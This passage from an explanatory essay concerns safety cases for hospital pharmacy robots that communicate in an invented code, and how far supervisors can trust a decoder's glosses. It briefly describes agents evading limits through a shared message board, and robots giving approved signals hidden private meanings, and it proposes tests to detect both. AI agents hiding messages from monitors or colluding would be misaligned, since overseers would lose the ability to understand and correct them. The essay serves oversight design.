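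The decoder might produce a fluent but false gloss, such as reading a report of a leak as "lift 2 free", with nothing on the screen to suggest an error. Even the possibility makes the third claim less useful, because a careful supervisor can't catch an error in a gloss that looks normal. If the staff find a real example, it also counts against the 0.1% limit. The case needs evidence that doesn't pass through the decoder, such as readings from the drawer sensors and random inspections of drawers that no robot has reported. For a hazard that no sensor can detect, the doubt remains, and someone with the authority to refuse approval has to decide whether to accept it.

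### What laws and agreed principles require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' relevant capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the risk of relying too much on the output. For the pharmacy, interpreting output correctly would include reading the glosses.

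The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The pharmacy's robots would probably belong to the second group, if they count as high-risk at all.

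Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum error rate for interpreting a system's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use, but it doesn't specify a number. A provider could declare that its decoder is 98% accurate, and the wording leaves unclear whether the provider must also give a separate figure for hazard reports.

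A consensus report that followed an international meeting in Singapore in May 2026 lists ten principles for managing AI agents. One is legibility, which means operators, users and affected outsiders should be able to follow an agent's plans, its choice of tools and the steps of its reasoning. The report separates this from auditability, which means investigators can reconstruct what an agent did, whether or not they understand why. It recommends that developers build displays that explain an agent's actions, and that organisations deploying agents choose which consequential decisions the display flags. It also recommends that agents have shared conventions for explaining their actions to each other and to people.

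The legibility principle sets no error rate and leaves the threshold for flagging a decision to the organisation that deploys the agent. According to the report's principle on human oversight, people who see too many requests for approval start approving them without scrutiny. A supervisor with hundreds of unknown messages to check would have the same problem.

General rules reasonably omit a numerical limit, because one that suits a pharmacy would be too strict for a film recommendation and too lax for an aircraft. Civil aviation could set its limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because it regulates one kind of system. But without a number, a hospital could satisfy a general rule with a readable display and never measure whether what its staff understand from the display is true. Its safety case therefore has to state a limit and justify it.

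### Can anyone meet this standard?

One objection is that assurance-grade understanding is unattainable for modern AI. Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network works, and showing by testing that error rates are very low can take longer than a human lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby seem to set an even higher standard. They hold that a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts its builders do not know about, and such doubts are always possible in a complicated system.

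The standard is easier to meet when it applies to a stated claim instead of a whole system. The staff can show that the decoder misreads six listed hazards at most 0.1% of the time on six wards without understanding everything the robots send. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that some doubts always remain. In practice, they require a comprehensive search for doubts and a conscious decision about each one found. An unknown hazard can still defeat the case, which is a reason to keep the backstops.

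The objection holds for broader claims. Nobody can currently show to this standard that a supervisor understands the hidden-state messages of agents built on large language models. Barrett and colleagues suggest that learning that we can't understand an advanced AI may itself be useful. Their procedure allows a verdict of "insufficient", after which the decision-maker should refuse approval or change the decision, as the RobotCorp team did. Lowering the standard until every system could meet it would remove the verdict that prevents harm.

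### Limits on what agents may do

Another objection is that safety doesn't have to come from understanding messages. The hospital could cap the robots' speed, lock the chemotherapy drawers and cut the power when a sensor detects a leak, all without a decoder. RobotCorp's safety case relied mainly on such controls, and in the pharmacy the sensors did more to protect patients from leaks than the glosses did.

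This is a good argument for starting with limits, but two kinds of harm remain. Some harm comes from actions the robots have to be free to take. A robot that brings a patient another patient's medicine has used only its ordinary permissions, and a message that confuses the two patients may be the only early sign. Limits can also fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's supposedly separate agents found a shared message board.

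Limits reduce how much the staff need to understand, and the safety case can show by how much. If a tested limit prevents a harm, the staff no longer have to rely on a gloss to prevent it. For the remaining harms, the hospital needs either assured readings or a decision to accept the risk.

### Tools that are only partly reliable

A demand for assurance could also lead hospitals to give up useful tools. A decoder that is right 98% of the time is much better than none, and the programs that translate hidden states into English have helped investigators find faulty training data. If a regulator banned every tool that couldn't support a safety claim, people would know less about their AI systems.

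A safety case needs assurance-grade understanding to claim that messages are understood, but a tool can be used without it. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that methods for explaining AI have a valuable role in assuring safety but are not sufficient on their own. The pharmacy can still use its decoder to compare versions of the robots' code, search the log for odd messages, or give engineers ideas to test.

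A safety case can allow staff to use the decoder's glosses on the ward under a one-sided rule. A gloss that reports a hazard may stop a robot, but a gloss that reports no problem may not cancel an alarm from a sensor or a person. If 20 of the decoder's 200 misreadings in four weeks were false hazards, the rule would cause 20 unnecessary stops, but a false "lift 2 free" could not overrule a leak sensor. Staff may come to treat a screen with no warnings as proof that all is well, so the case should state that it isn't, and nobody should remove a sensor or a human inspection because the decoder seems to be working.

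### Narrower claims and fixed vocabularies

The staff can narrow a claim that the evidence can't support. "The supervisor understands the robots' messages" could become "the supervisor will correctly read reports of these six hazards on wards 1 to 6 until the next software update". Each restriction leaves the staff less to test, but it doesn't make the excluded cases safe. A hazard left off the list still needs a sensor, a patrol or a rule that keeps the robots away from it.

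Narrowing can also be a way to hide problems. Barrett and colleagues count it as a warning sign when a case becomes coherent only because its builders have narrowed the system's boundary. The staff can guard against this by listing everything they have excluded and the protection that covers each item, and by asking someone who wants the robots removed to look for gaps in the list.

The hospital could replace the invented code with a fixed vocabulary instead of narrowing its claim about the code. If each message consists of one of 20 signals and one of 40 drawers on one of six wards, there are 20 × 40 × 6 = 4,800 possible messages. At one a second, a program can send them all through the display in 80 minutes and compare the displayed text with a table written by people. Staff could not do the same for the six-symbol messages in the game of Levy and colleagues, because there are about 69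 billion possible strings.

Checking the whole table removes translation errors, but robots can still misuse the messages. A robot might send "corridor blocked" when it has found a leak, so the staff still have to stage hazards and see which messages the robots choose. Robots that keep training together might also give the official messages private meanings. If they can choose freely among 4,800 messages, each one could convey about 12 yes-or-no facts, and the order and timing of messages could convey more.

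Swapping messages in the simulator would help detect this. If the robots use "lift 2 free" only for its official meaning, it should affect the others in the same way whichever robot sends it. Any consistent difference would suggest that the signal carries extra information. The designers could also stop training once the vocabulary is in place and have a program send the signals at fixed times.

The hospital can impose a vocabulary on its own robots, but not on other organisations' robots. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs all the agents, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. For a supplier's delivery robots, the hospital would need a contract that fixes the signals and allows both sides to test them. No such contract would be possible with unknown agents on the internet,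 so the pharmacy's robots should act on an outside message only when it matches a permitted signal and staff can check its content independently.
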